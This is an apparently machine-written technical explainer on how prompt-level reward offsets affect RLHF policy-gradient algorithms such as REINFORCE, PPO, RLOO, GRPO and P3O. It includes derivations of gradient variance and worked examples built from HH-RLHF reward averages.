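# Which RLHF policy-gradient algorithms are sensitive to prompt-level reward offsets

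## Why reward scores differ between kinds of prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) splits the standard procedure into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers written by people. Next, they show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one the annotators prefer, and use these records to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model.

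The second stage relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma, and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check recent sources. The annotator prefers the second. This comparison ranks the two answers to that question but gives no information on how either compares with an answer to a different question.

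Reward models nevertheless put all answers on one numerical scale, and a model can score every answer to one kind of prompt above every answer to another kind for reasons unrelated to quality. A prompt-level offset, δ(x), is the same number added to the reward of every response to prompt x. A category offset is a prompt-level offset shared by all prompts of one kind, such as ordinary requests for help or prompts that test for harmful replies. How much trouble an offset causes depends on the algorithm used in the third stage. The candidates are REINFORCE (the oldest and simplest policy-gradient method), proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

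### From scores to policy updates

The language model under training is the policy, π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. In each training step the algorithm draws a batch of prompts, the policy samples one or more responses to each, and the reward model gives each response a score r(x, y). The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters along an estimated gradient. For N sampled responses it is

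g = (1/N) Σᵢ A(xᵢ, yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled response. It is called the score function, but it is unrelated to the reward model's scores. The advantage A weights this gradient, so a step makes the response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. An advantage larger in magnitude gives a larger step.

In the simplest case, the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, A = r − b. Without a baseline, if a reward model output only negative numbers, training would push down the probability of every response in the batch, including the good ones. The algorithms choose b differently. REINFORCE can use the mean reward of the whole batch. PPO uses a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. RLOO and GRPO compute the baseline from the rewards within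 a group, the K responses that the policy samples for one prompt in one training step. Some algorithms also rescale r − b, in which case "advantage" means the rescaled value.

One further term is common to nearly all RLHF training. A learned reward is imperfect, and a policy that pursues it without restraint can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model from the first stage. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the full objective as

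J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy's distribution over responses lies from the reference model's, and β > 0 sets the price. For a single sampled response the penalty comes to β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. This quantity varies from one response to the next, so it is not itself a prompt-level offset, and it is zero as long as the policy still equals the reference model.

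### The Bradley–Terry loss and the level of reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one response, y⁺, to the other, y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices. For one pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ the loss is

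L(r) = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Now add δ(x) to the reward of both responses:

[r(x, y⁺) + δ(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + δ(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

and therefore L(r + δ) = L(r).

The offset δ cancels before the loss is computed, whatever its size or sign. Liu and colleagues discuss the case of one constant shared by all rewards, but δ can differ at every prompt. Chi and colleagues note that the true reward is identifiable only up to a prompt-dependent shift, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, draws the same conclusion about the zero level of a learned reward. A dataset with 100,000 distinct prompts therefore leaves 100,000 offsets undetermined. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not determine them, because each new pair also consists of two answers to one prompt.

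The trained network still outputs some level for each prompt, and its architecture suggests where that level comes from. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry model applies only to items that can be compared directly. Strictly, each prompt therefore has its own Bradley–Terry model, and a reward model merges them all into one set of parameters. The score is usually w·h(x, y), where h is a language model's last hidden state after reading the prompt and response, and w is a randomly initialized weight vector. The loss depends only on w·[h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]. Anything the two hidden states share, such as traces of the prompt's topic and phrasing, cancels out of the loss but remains in the score. Training adjusts w and h to get the differences right, which also shifts the levels. Because prompts of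 one kind resemble each other, one would expect their levels to shift together, producing a category offset.

Because the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, a prompt's average score may not be entirely arbitrary. If annotators disliked some trait in many pairs, the model may give a low score to any response with that trait, even when both responses to a prompt have it. A low average for one category of prompt can therefore reflect worse answers as well as an arbitrary offset, and preference data that only compares responses to the same prompt cannot separate the two.

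Some training methods constrain the reward level, but only on average. Chi and colleagues consider only reward functions whose mean over all prompts and responses is zero. Hong and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the sum of the rewards in each batch towards zero. Neither condition fixes the level for each prompt. With equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, a reward model could satisfy both conditions while placing one category as far above zero as the other is below it.

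None of this changes which policy is best under the objective J. For a given reward the optimal policy has a closed form,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to x and makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding δ(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(δ(x)/β) and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays as it was. Only the value of the objective moves, by the average of δ(x) over prompts, as Chi and colleagues show. An offset also leaves the expected gradient unchanged under conditions that the next section derives. If it does damage, the damage has to come from the route that an algorithm takes towards the optimum, with finite batches, approximate baselines and updates that are not plain gradient steps.

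### The gap in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much average reward can differ between kinds of prompt in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models for one pass over HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, which has one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. The first two columns of numbers below are the average scores they report, and the other two are calculated from those.

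| Category | Chosen | Rejected | Mean of the two | Gap within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.39 | −2.26 | −1.83 | 0.87 |
| Harmless | −4.15 | −5.23 | −4.69 | 1.08 |

In both categories, the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. But the two category means differ by about 2.87, roughly three times the gap between chosen and rejected answers in a pair. The average rejected answer in the helpful data scores 1.89 higher than the average chosen answer in the harmless data.

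Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, does not reveal these offsets. It depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, so an offset shared by both answers cancels, as it does in the loss. The model picks the chosen answer in 74.38% of the helpful pairs and 73.23% of the harmless pairs, so it ranks answers about equally well in both categories. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two reward models with an added fairness term. Those models' scores are much closer together across categories, and their overall accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original model's. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar disparity between categories on Reward Bench, a benchmark outside the training data.

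The table averages rewards over different answers to different prompts, so it does not prove that the reward model adds one fixed number to every helpful answer. Part of the gap may be the difference in answer quality described above, and Ouyang and colleagues grant that absolute rewards from different domains are generally not comparable. Their term "reward unfairness" covers length bias and social bias as well as category bias. A length bias raises the reward of the longer of two answers to the same prompt. That changes the difference between the two rewards, so it is not a prompt-level offset, and a baseline that depends only on the prompt cannot remove it.

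The paper concludes from the category gap that when developers use such rewards for rejection sampling or reinforcement learning, the model becomes more helpful and neglects harmlessness. It argues that training favours one type of data because a policy maximises reward, and a dispreferred answer to one prompt can have a higher reward than a preferred answer to another.

High scores on helpfulness prompts can clearly crowd out learning about harmlessness in some forms of rejection sampling. If a developer pools the answers to all prompts and keeps those that score above −3 for further training, the average scores in the table imply that both answers to helpfulness prompts pass and both answers to harmlessness prompts fail. If the developer instead keeps the best answer to each prompt, the offset has no effect. The argument is incomplete for reinforcement learning, because the policy does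 not choose its prompts. On a harmlessness prompt, it can move probability from the answer at −5.23 to the answer at −4.15, but it cannot get −1.39 by answering a different prompt. Crowding out can therefore happen only if the algorithm lets the level of reward affect the update, which depends on the baseline and the steps after it.

Ouyang and colleagues state in their limitations section that they validated their method only on Bradley–Terry reward models and on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or updates on sampled responses. The DPO loss contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so an offset cancels as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss. They did not test PPO or GRPO. They evaluated their policies on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two benchmarks of general answer quality, and did not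 measure the harmlessness of any trained policy. The paper is good evidence that large category gaps occur in ordinary reward models, but its claim that reinforcement learning neglects harmlessness is so far a conjecture.

### The example batch

The four averages make a convenient small example for comparing the algorithms. The example batch consists of one helpfulness prompt and one harmlessness prompt, with two responses to each:

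| Prompt | Response | Reward | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Better | −1.39 | ½ |
| Helpful | Worse | −2.26 | ½ |
| Harmless | Better | −4.15 | ½ |
| Harmless | Worse | −5.23 | ½ |

The policy can give only these two responses to each prompt, each with probability one half. The KL penalty is zero, as at the start of training. The numbers are only illustrative. They are averages over dataset pairs whose answers did not come from a policy in training, and the scores of real responses from a single policy may be closer together or further apart. With two samples per prompt, the policy would also often draw the same response twice. The batch above shows the case where each response appears once.

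Suppose the policy has one parameter θ per prompt and gives the better response with probability σ(θ) and the worse with probability 1 − σ(θ). At θ = 0, both probabilities are one half. The score function, which is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ, is then +½ for the better response and −½ for the worse, so a useful update raises θ for both prompts.

The expected reward is −1.825 for the helpfulness prompt and −4.69 for the harmlessness prompt. Within a prompt, the two rewards are 0.435 or 0.54 above and below that value. The policy can learn only from this spread between responses to the same prompt, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variance of the four scores. The difference between the prompts accounts for the rest.

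In this example, the whole difference of 2.865 between the two means is treated as a category offset. Adding 2.865 to both harmless scores removes the offset and changes them from −4.15 and −5.23 to −1.285 and −2.365. The gap between them is still 1.08, so the Bradley–Terry model still gives the better response a 75% chance of winning, and the loss on the pair is still 0.29. An algorithm is invariant if adding a prompt-level offset doesn't change its policy update on the same samples. An invariant algorithm must therefore make the same update on the example batch with either pair of harmless scores.

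## What an offset does to the expected gradient and to its variance

A policy-gradient step depends on which responses the policy samples. The expected gradient is the average over all the samples it could have drawn. An offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't change this average, but it changes the gradient from each sample, so it can make the estimate noisier.

### The score function averages to zero

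Fix a prompt x. Whatever the policy's parameters are, the probabilities of all responses to x sum to one. Since ∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x), the average of the score function over the policy's own responses is

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Now take a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response, and add an offset δ(x) to every reward:

E[(r(x, y) + δ(x) − b) ∇log π(y|x)] = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)] + δ(x) E[∇log π(y|x)].

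The offset is the same for every response to x, so it comes out of the expectation and multiplies the expected gradient of the response's log-probability, which is zero. The offset therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for each prompt and for any mixture of prompts. The baseline b drops out for the same reason, so the expected policy gradient stays the same even if b changes when the offset is added.

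For the harmlessness prompt in the example batch, the score function is ±½, and the expected gradient with no baseline is ½ · ½ · (−4.15) + ½ · (−½) · (−5.23) = 0.27. The corrected scores of −1.285 and −2.365 also give 0.27, which is a quarter of the gap between the two responses' scores.

Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that the average REINFORCE update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that is independent of the output, given the input and the network's weights. The paper's episodic version of REINFORCE applies to a language model that writes a response token by token and receives one reward at the end. This version multiplies the sum of the score functions of all the steps by the reward minus the baseline.

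If b were the sampled response's own reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) restates, for language models, the condition that rules this out: a baseline may use the prompt, or anything else that is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. The paper's method predicts the expected reward from the model's internal states while it writes a response. Using that prediction as the baseline for the same response would bias the gradient, so the method samples two responses to each prompt and uses the prediction from each as the baseline for the other.

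### How much noise a residual offset adds

The residual offset d is the part of δ(x) that remains in the advantage after the baseline is subtracted. A baseline that ignores the offset leaves d = δ(x), and a baseline that follows it exactly leaves d = 0. Write s for the score function and A for the advantage without the offset. The gradient from a single sample is then (A + d)s, and its second moment, the mean of its squared length, is

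E‖(A + d)s‖² = E[A²‖s‖²] + 2d E[A‖s‖²] + d² E[‖s‖²].

An offset d doesn't change the expected gradient, so the variance, summed over all parameters, changes by exactly as much as the second moment. The usual estimate of this change includes only its quadratic term, d² times the mean squared norm of the score function. By this estimate, doubling the offset quadruples the added variance. Because the score functions of different tokens are uncorrelated, the mean squared norm for a whole response is the sum of the values for its tokens, so the same offset usually adds more variance when responses are longer.

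Suppose the baseline is −1.825 for both prompts in the example batch. That equals the expected reward on the helpfulness prompt, but on the harmlessness prompt it leaves a residual offset of d = −2.865, so the two advantages are −2.325 and −3.405. Sampling the better response changes θ by −1.16 (times the learning rate), which is the wrong direction, and sampling the worse one changes it by +1.70. The average change is still 0.27, but the standard deviation is 1.43. Without the residual offset, either response would change θ by exactly 0.27.

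This noise doesn't appear in the example batch because each response occurs once, so the score functions sum to zero and the offset cancels. Two independent draws from the policy produce such a batch only half the time. A quarter of the time, both draws are the better response and the average gradient is −1.16. In the remaining quarter, both are the worse response and the average gradient is +1.70.

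The usual estimate leaves out the cross term, 2d E[A‖s‖²]. In the example, this term is zero once A is measured from the prompt's expected reward, because both responses have a score function of the same size, but it isn't zero in general. Suppose the policy has learned to give the better harmless response 90% of the time. The score function is then 0.1 for the better response and −0.9 for the worse, so the rare, worse response has a much larger gradient. For an offset of 2.865 in either direction, the d² term is 0.74. The cross term is −0.45 for a positive offset and +0.45 for a negative one, so the variance rises by 0.29 or 1.18, respectively.

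An offset can even reduce the variance. In this case a residual offset of +0.864 would remove it entirely, because the expected reward is not the baseline with the least variance. That baseline is

b* = E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²],

which gives more weight to the rewards of responses with large score functions. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse baselines as control variates, a standard statistical device in which one adds a term of known mean to an estimate in order to reduce its variance. An earlier conference paper of the same title, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), shows that the variance under any baseline is the minimum variance plus a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline. For a single prompt, the extra variance is (b − b*)² E[‖s‖²]. A residual offset d has the same effect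 as lowering the baseline by d. The d² term is therefore the whole cost if the baseline was b* to begin with, and a good approximation if the offset is much larger than the distance from b to b*.

Averaging over a batch reduces the noise. For B responses in total, with m responses to each prompt, Choi and colleagues write the covariance of the gradient estimate as

Σ_w/B + mΣ_b/B,

where Σ_w describes how much the gradient varies between responses to the same prompt, and Σ_b how much the average gradient varies between prompts. An offset changes no prompt's average gradient, so a fixed residual offset affects only Σ_w. Its noise falls in proportion to 1/B however the batch is divided among prompts.

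Training on several kinds of prompt also adds gradient noise that doesn't come from offsets. Choi and colleagues estimated the gradient variance of a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks where a program checks the answers. The variance was higher with eight responses to each prompt than with one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the difference was larger on a mixture of domains than on mathematics alone. They subtracted a baseline computed from eight other responses to the same prompt, which would have removed an offset, so the larger difference must have another cause. Noisy gradients in a run that mixes categories are therefore weak evidence of an offset.

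### Three kinds of insensitivity

"The offset makes no difference" can mean that the algorithm makes identical updates on every batch, that its expected updates are the same, or that training ends at the same policy. An algorithm that makes identical updates is invariant, and it is insensitive in all three senses because two runs with the same random seed, one with the offset and one without, draw the same responses and make the same updates throughout. Equal expected updates do not guarantee the same final policy.

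Williams gives a counterexample in which a single unit chooses between two outputs with positive rewards and a baseline of zero. The average update favours the better output, yet the unit can still converge to the worse one. The same can happen on the harmlessness prompt if we add 6 to both scores, making them 1.85 and 0.77. With no baseline, sampling the better response raises θ by 0.925 and sampling the worse lowers it by 0.385, so either response becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it. If the policy happens to sample the worse response a few times at the start, it becomes more likely to sample it again and may eventually stop sampling the better one. A baseline between the two rewards prevents this, because either sample then makes the better response more likely.

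With the original scores of −4.15 and −5.23 and no baseline, the updates are also noisy, but each one makes the sampled response less likely, so a run of draws of one response makes it rarer. The sign of a residual offset therefore matters as well as its size. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) isolates the effect of the sign by comparing two baselines, one ½ above the minimum-variance baseline and the other ½ below it. The two give gradient estimates of equal variance, but their learning curves differ qualitatively. The paper calls updates "committal" if they make the policy likely to choose the same actions again. A low baseline, or a positive residual offset, tends to produce such updates.

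The paper also shows that natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities, can converge to a suboptimal policy even with the minimum-variance baseline. Some larger baselines guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using the expected reward as the baseline can also ensure that this algorithm reaches a globally optimal policy. It measures how aggressively the updates commit to an action by how fast the probability of all other actions would shrink if the algorithm sampled that action forever. Earlier work had suggested that limiting this commitment may matter more than reducing variance.

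These results are for simple choice problems with a fixed set of actions. A language model trains on large batches, and the KL penalty pulls it back when it concentrates on a few responses, so it is probably less likely to settle permanently on a bad answer. But the results do show that an unchanged expected gradient does not guarantee an unchanged trained policy.

### Reward equivalence and invariance

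*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the strictest of these standards. Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = δ(x) for every prompt x and response y, where δ depends only on the prompt. An algorithm is invariant if it makes identical policy updates under any two equivalent rewards, given the same prompts and responses. The argument for invariance is that changing δ can reverse the order of any two responses to different prompts without changing the fit to the preference data.

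Their algorithm, P3O, achieves invariance by using rewards only in pairs. Take the expected reward on the prompt as the baseline, and write that expectation as an average over a second, independent response y₂. The gradient for the first response y₁ then contains only r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Exchanging the names of the two responses and averaging the two versions gives the pairwise policy gradient

½ E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x))].

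A prompt-level offset cancels in the first bracket for every pair of responses, before any averaging. The full algorithm adds probability ratios to reuse samples from a slightly older policy. It also adds clipping, which stops an update once the policy's probabilities have moved far enough.

On the harmlessness prompt, the pairwise estimate is 0.54 when the policy draws two different responses and zero when it draws the same one twice, which again averages 0.27. Its standard deviation is 0.27, compared with about 1.01 for the average of two ordinary samples with d = −2.865. An estimate unaffected by the offset can therefore still be noisy.

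In Theorem 2, Wu and colleagues state that P3O and DPO are invariant to a prompt-level offset δ(x) and that PPO is not, given the same initial critic. They consider an online version of DPO, in which the reward model labels fresh pairs of responses. It labels y₁ as preferred with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where the offset cancels. In PPO, the advantage of a single-token response is r(x, y) − V(x), where V is the critic's prediction. Adding δ(x) to the reward leaves this advantage unchanged only if V(x) also rises by δ(x). If two runs start from the same critic, one with reward r and the other with r + δ, their first updates therefore differ by δ(x) times the score function.

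The theorem is about updates on fixed samples, and its proof does not show that an offset changes PPO's expected gradient. In the single-token case, the updates with and without the offset differ by δ(x)∇log π(y|x), which averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy. Before clipping takes effect, the offset therefore changes PPO's update on a given sample but not its expected update. The difference also shrinks as the critic learns the offset.

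PPO usually spreads the final reward back over earlier tokens with a discount. If the discount factor is below one and the critic is held fixed, the offset that reaches a token shrinks with the number of tokens still to come. That number depends on the sampled response, so the discounted offset does too, and the zero-mean argument does not remove it.

Wu and colleagues also compared P3O with PPO on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers in 57.0% of comparisons. This result does not isolate the effect of invariance, because P3O also has no critic and updates on whole responses instead of single tokens, and no experiment varied only the offset. GPT-4 judged only helpfulness, so the win rate does not measure harmlessness.

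### The claim that a higher-scoring category attracts the policy

If p(x) is the share of prompt x in training, an offset δ(x) adds Σ_x p(x)δ(x) to the expected reward. The policy does not choose its prompts, so this sum is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. The claim by Ouyang and colleagues that training favours the higher-scoring category therefore does not follow from the objective.

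A prompt-level offset adds nothing to the expected gradient even though a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, because the zero-mean proof covers the gradient with respect to all the parameters. Large rewards on helpfulness prompts can still change behaviour on harmlessness prompts in individual updates. If the policy samples a compliant answer to a harmless request and receives a large positive advantage, the step may also make compliance with harmful requests more likely. The offset's contributions cancel when averaged over the policy's possible responses to the same prompt, including their effects on other prompts, so parameter sharing spreads only zero-mean noise from the offset to other categories.

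The experiments by Ouyang and colleagues do not settle the matter either. Adding their fairness term to DPO raised a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.71% to 20.48%. But DPO is already invariant to prompt-level offsets, and the fairness term also contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the improvement must come from something other than removing an offset, perhaps from more even gaps between chosen and rejected answers.

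The claim holds only if some other mechanism turns the noise into an average change. One candidate is clipping combined with repeated updates on the same samples, because a clipped update is no longer proportional to the advantage. Another is training on whole conversations, where the model's first reply can influence what the user asks next, and therefore the offset on that later prompt. If later turns also earn reward, the policy can increase its reward by steering the conversation towards a high-scoring topic.

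### Offsets that depend on the response

The cancellation fails as soon as the added number varies between responses to the same prompt. If the reward changes by c(x, y), the expected gradient on that prompt changes by

E[c(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)] = ∇ E[c(x, y)],

the gradient of the average of c under the policy. This is zero for all policies only if c is the same for every response. Otherwise c acts as an additional reward, and training pursues it along with the original one.

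Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, is a historical example. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and a rule that selects one of their scores for each response. A response received its safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as one that might elicit unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it received its helpfulness score. The algorithm then converted the selected score to log-odds, which can take any value.

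The two reward models have no common zero, because adding a constant c to all the helpfulness model's log-odds would leave its fit to the preference data unchanged. This constant acts mostly as a prompt-level offset between tagged and untagged prompts. But on an untagged prompt, only responses that pass the safety threshold receive c, so the expected gradient changes by c times the gradient of the probability of passing. This change rewards the policy for passing if c is positive and penalises it if c is negative.

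Suppose the policy gives two responses to an untagged prompt with equal probability. One passes the threshold and receives its helpfulness score, 0.4 in log-odds. The other fails and receives its safety score, −2.2 in log-odds, or 0.10 on the original scale. With the same one-parameter policy as in the example batch, the expected gradient towards the passing response is ¼ · (0.4 + 2.2) = 0.65. If the helpfulness model's scores were all 3 points lower, the passing response would receive −2.6, and the expected gradient would be −0.10. The policy would then learn to prefer the unsafe response, even though both reward models would still rank all responses in the same order as before.

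No choice of baseline can correct this. A baseline that is independent of the sampled response does not change the expected gradient, and when one response to a prompt passes and another fails, the difference between their rewards still contains c. In the optimal policy under the objective J, c also multiplies the odds of a passing response against a failing one by exp(c/β). To remove the effect, developers would have to put the two reward models on a common scale before combining them.

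## REINFORCE with a batch-mean baseline

When an offset is the same for every response to a prompt, the baseline determines how much of it stays in the advantage as noise. The cheapest baseline is a single number for the whole batch. In each step the algorithm draws N prompts, the policy samples one response to each, and the advantage is the reward minus the batch's mean reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, with r̄ = (1/N) Σⱼ rⱼ.

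A batch-mean baseline needs no critic and only one response per prompt. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the batch mean, divides the result by the batch's standard deviation, and applies PPO's clipping. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses a running mean of all rewards since the start of training, an idea it credits to Williams.

Adding a prompt-level offset δ(x) to the rewards changes the advantage of response i by δ(xᵢ) − δ̄, where δ̄ is the mean offset in the batch. The algorithm is therefore invariant to a constant shared by all prompts, which cancels exactly, but not to offsets that differ between prompts. The residual offsets δ(xᵢ) − δ̄ sum to zero over the batch, so if one category of prompts has a positive residual offset, another must have a negative one.

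### Each reward enters its own baseline

The batch mean contains rᵢ itself, so it isn't quite independent of the response whose gradient it weights. Let b₋ᵢ be the mean of the other N − 1 rewards. Then

rᵢ − r̄ = (1 − 1/N)(rᵢ − b₋ᵢ).

Since b₋ᵢ does not depend on response i, the bracket on the right gives an unbiased gradient estimate. Using the batch mean therefore multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N without changing its direction. For a batch of one helpful and one harmless response from the example, the expected change on each prompt is half what the unbiased estimate would give. With 1,024 responses, the reduction is about 0.1%.

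Dividing by 1 − 1/N corrects this, as does leaving the response's own reward out of the mean. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes RLOO's exactly unbiased gradient to leaving that reward out. A running mean of earlier rewards needs no correction, but it lags behind the policy. If the average reward has risen steadily since the start, the mean of all past rewards is about halfway between the first average and the current one, which leaves an extra positive residual offset on every prompt.

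### The example batch

The algorithm ignores which rewards belong to the same prompt, so the four scores in the example batch can be treated as scores for responses to four different prompts, two of each kind. The mean score is −3.26. The last column, multiplied by the learning rate, gives the change in θ, the log-odds of the better response, when the policy samples the response in that row.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | Advantage | Change in θ |
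|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Better | −1.39 | +1.87 | +0.93 |
| Helpful | Worse | −2.26 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| Harmless | Better | −4.15 | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| Harmless | Worse | −5.23 | −1.97 | +0.99 |

Sampling the worse helpful response makes it more likely because its advantage is positive, and sampling the better harmless response makes it less likely because its advantage is negative. Half of the possible draws therefore move θ in the wrong direction.

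With the baseline held at −3.26, as in a large batch with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the mean change in θ is 0.22 for the helpfulness prompt and 0.27 for the harmlessness prompt, the same as without an offset. The standard deviation is 0.72 for both, and it comes entirely from the residual offsets of +1.43 and −1.43, which the score function multiplies by ±½.

If the baseline were each prompt's own expected reward, the standard deviation would be zero, but only because the two responses are equally likely. If the policy already gave the better harmless response 90% of the time, the same choice of baseline would leave a standard deviation of 0.26 around a mean of 0.10.

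The signs of the residual offsets also matter. *Beyond variance reduction* describes updates like those for the high-scoring category as committal and those for the low-scoring one as non-committal. Chance differences in early samples would likely have a more lasting effect on helpful answers, while harmless answers would likely stay varied for longer than the scores warrant. This asymmetry affects the path of training but not the expected gradient.

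### When one category is rare

Training sets rarely contain equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts, and the batch mean is closer to the mean reward of the more common kind. If a share p of the prompts is helpful and the mean reward for helpful prompts is higher by Δ, the residual offsets are (1 − p)Δ for helpful prompts and −pΔ for harmless ones. The following figures use the example's gap of Δ = 2.865.

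| Harmless share | Batch mean | Residual offset, helpful | Residual offset, harmless | Standard deviation of change in θ, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.26 | +1.43 | −1.43 | 0.72 |
| 10% | −2.11 | +0.29 | −2.58 | 1.29 |
| 1% | −1.85 | +0.03 | −2.84 | 1.42 |

When 90% of the prompts are helpful, the worse response to a helpful prompt now gets an advantage of −0.15, so every sample on those prompts moves θ in the right direction. This holds as long as harmless prompts make up less than about 15% of the batch. On the harmless prompts, the better response gets an advantage of −2.04 and the worse one gets −3.12, so sampling the better response pushes its probability down more than twice as hard as before.

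Averaged over all prompts, the squared residual offset is p(1 − p)Δ². It falls from 2.05 with equal shares to 0.74 with a 90:10 split, so a developer who monitors only the overall gradient noise would see an improvement. But the harmless prompts account for a fraction p of this average, or nine tenths at the 90:10 split, and the squared residual offset on each of them rises from 2.05 to 6.65.

The rare category also has fewer samples to average out its noise. Suppose that all harmless prompts share a single θ and that a batch holds 1,024 responses. With equal shares, 512 harmless responses give an average change of 0.27 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With a 10% share, there are about 102 responses and the standard deviation is 0.13. With a 1% share, there are about ten responses and the standard deviation is 0.45, which is larger than the average change. A behaviour common to many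 prompts, such as declining to help with violence, can therefore be learned despite a large offset if the category is well represented, but a behaviour learned from only one prompt gets no such averaging within a step.

Replacing the batch mean with another constant would not help much. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) notes that the mean reward is the constant baseline with the least variance only if rewards are uncorrelated with the squared size of the score function. If helpful responses were longer and had twice the mean squared score function of harmless ones, the best constant for the example with equal shares would be about −2.78, which would reduce the noise from the residual offsets by 11%. The other 89% would remain because one constant cannot match the offsets of both categories.

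### Unequal prompts in mathematics training

Prompts can also differ in expected reward because some are easier for the policy than others, and subtracting the batch mean then leaves the same kind of residual in the advantage as an offset does. Mathematics problems with automatically checked answers allow a clean measurement of this effect, because every reward is 0 or 1 and a prompt's expected reward is the chance of a correct answer.

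In *BASIS*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on each problem from 256 attempts. They then drew 500 batches of 64 problems and measured how far the batch-mean baseline lay from each problem's success rate. As the standard deviation of success rates within a batch rose from 0.21 to 0.31, the baseline's mean squared error nearly doubled. The square of the standard deviation predicts this increase, since it rises by a factor of 1.9 between the midpoints of their lowest and highest standard-deviation ranges.

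The increase comes from using one baseline for problems with different success rates. The resulting error was accordingly largest on the easiest and hardest problems. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the variance of the batch baseline, but the mean of 64 rewards between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most about 0.004, while the squared spread of success rates runs from about 0.05 to 0.09.

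They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several update rules and baselines, using 512 responses per step for 300 steps in every run. GPG is a variant of GRPO without probability ratios, and GSPO uses one ratio per response instead of one per token. The scores are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Update rule | Zero baseline, one response | Batch mean, one response | Group mean, eight responses |
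|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.2% | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| GPG | 22.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| GSPO | 45.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

With a zero baseline, the residual offset on each prompt is its full success rate, and no wrong answer gets a negative advantage. Two of the three runs collapsed in this setting. Subtracting the batch mean prevented the collapse, and the remaining gap to the group mean was 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The third run did not collapse even without a baseline, so the harm from a residual offset also depends on the rest of the update rule.

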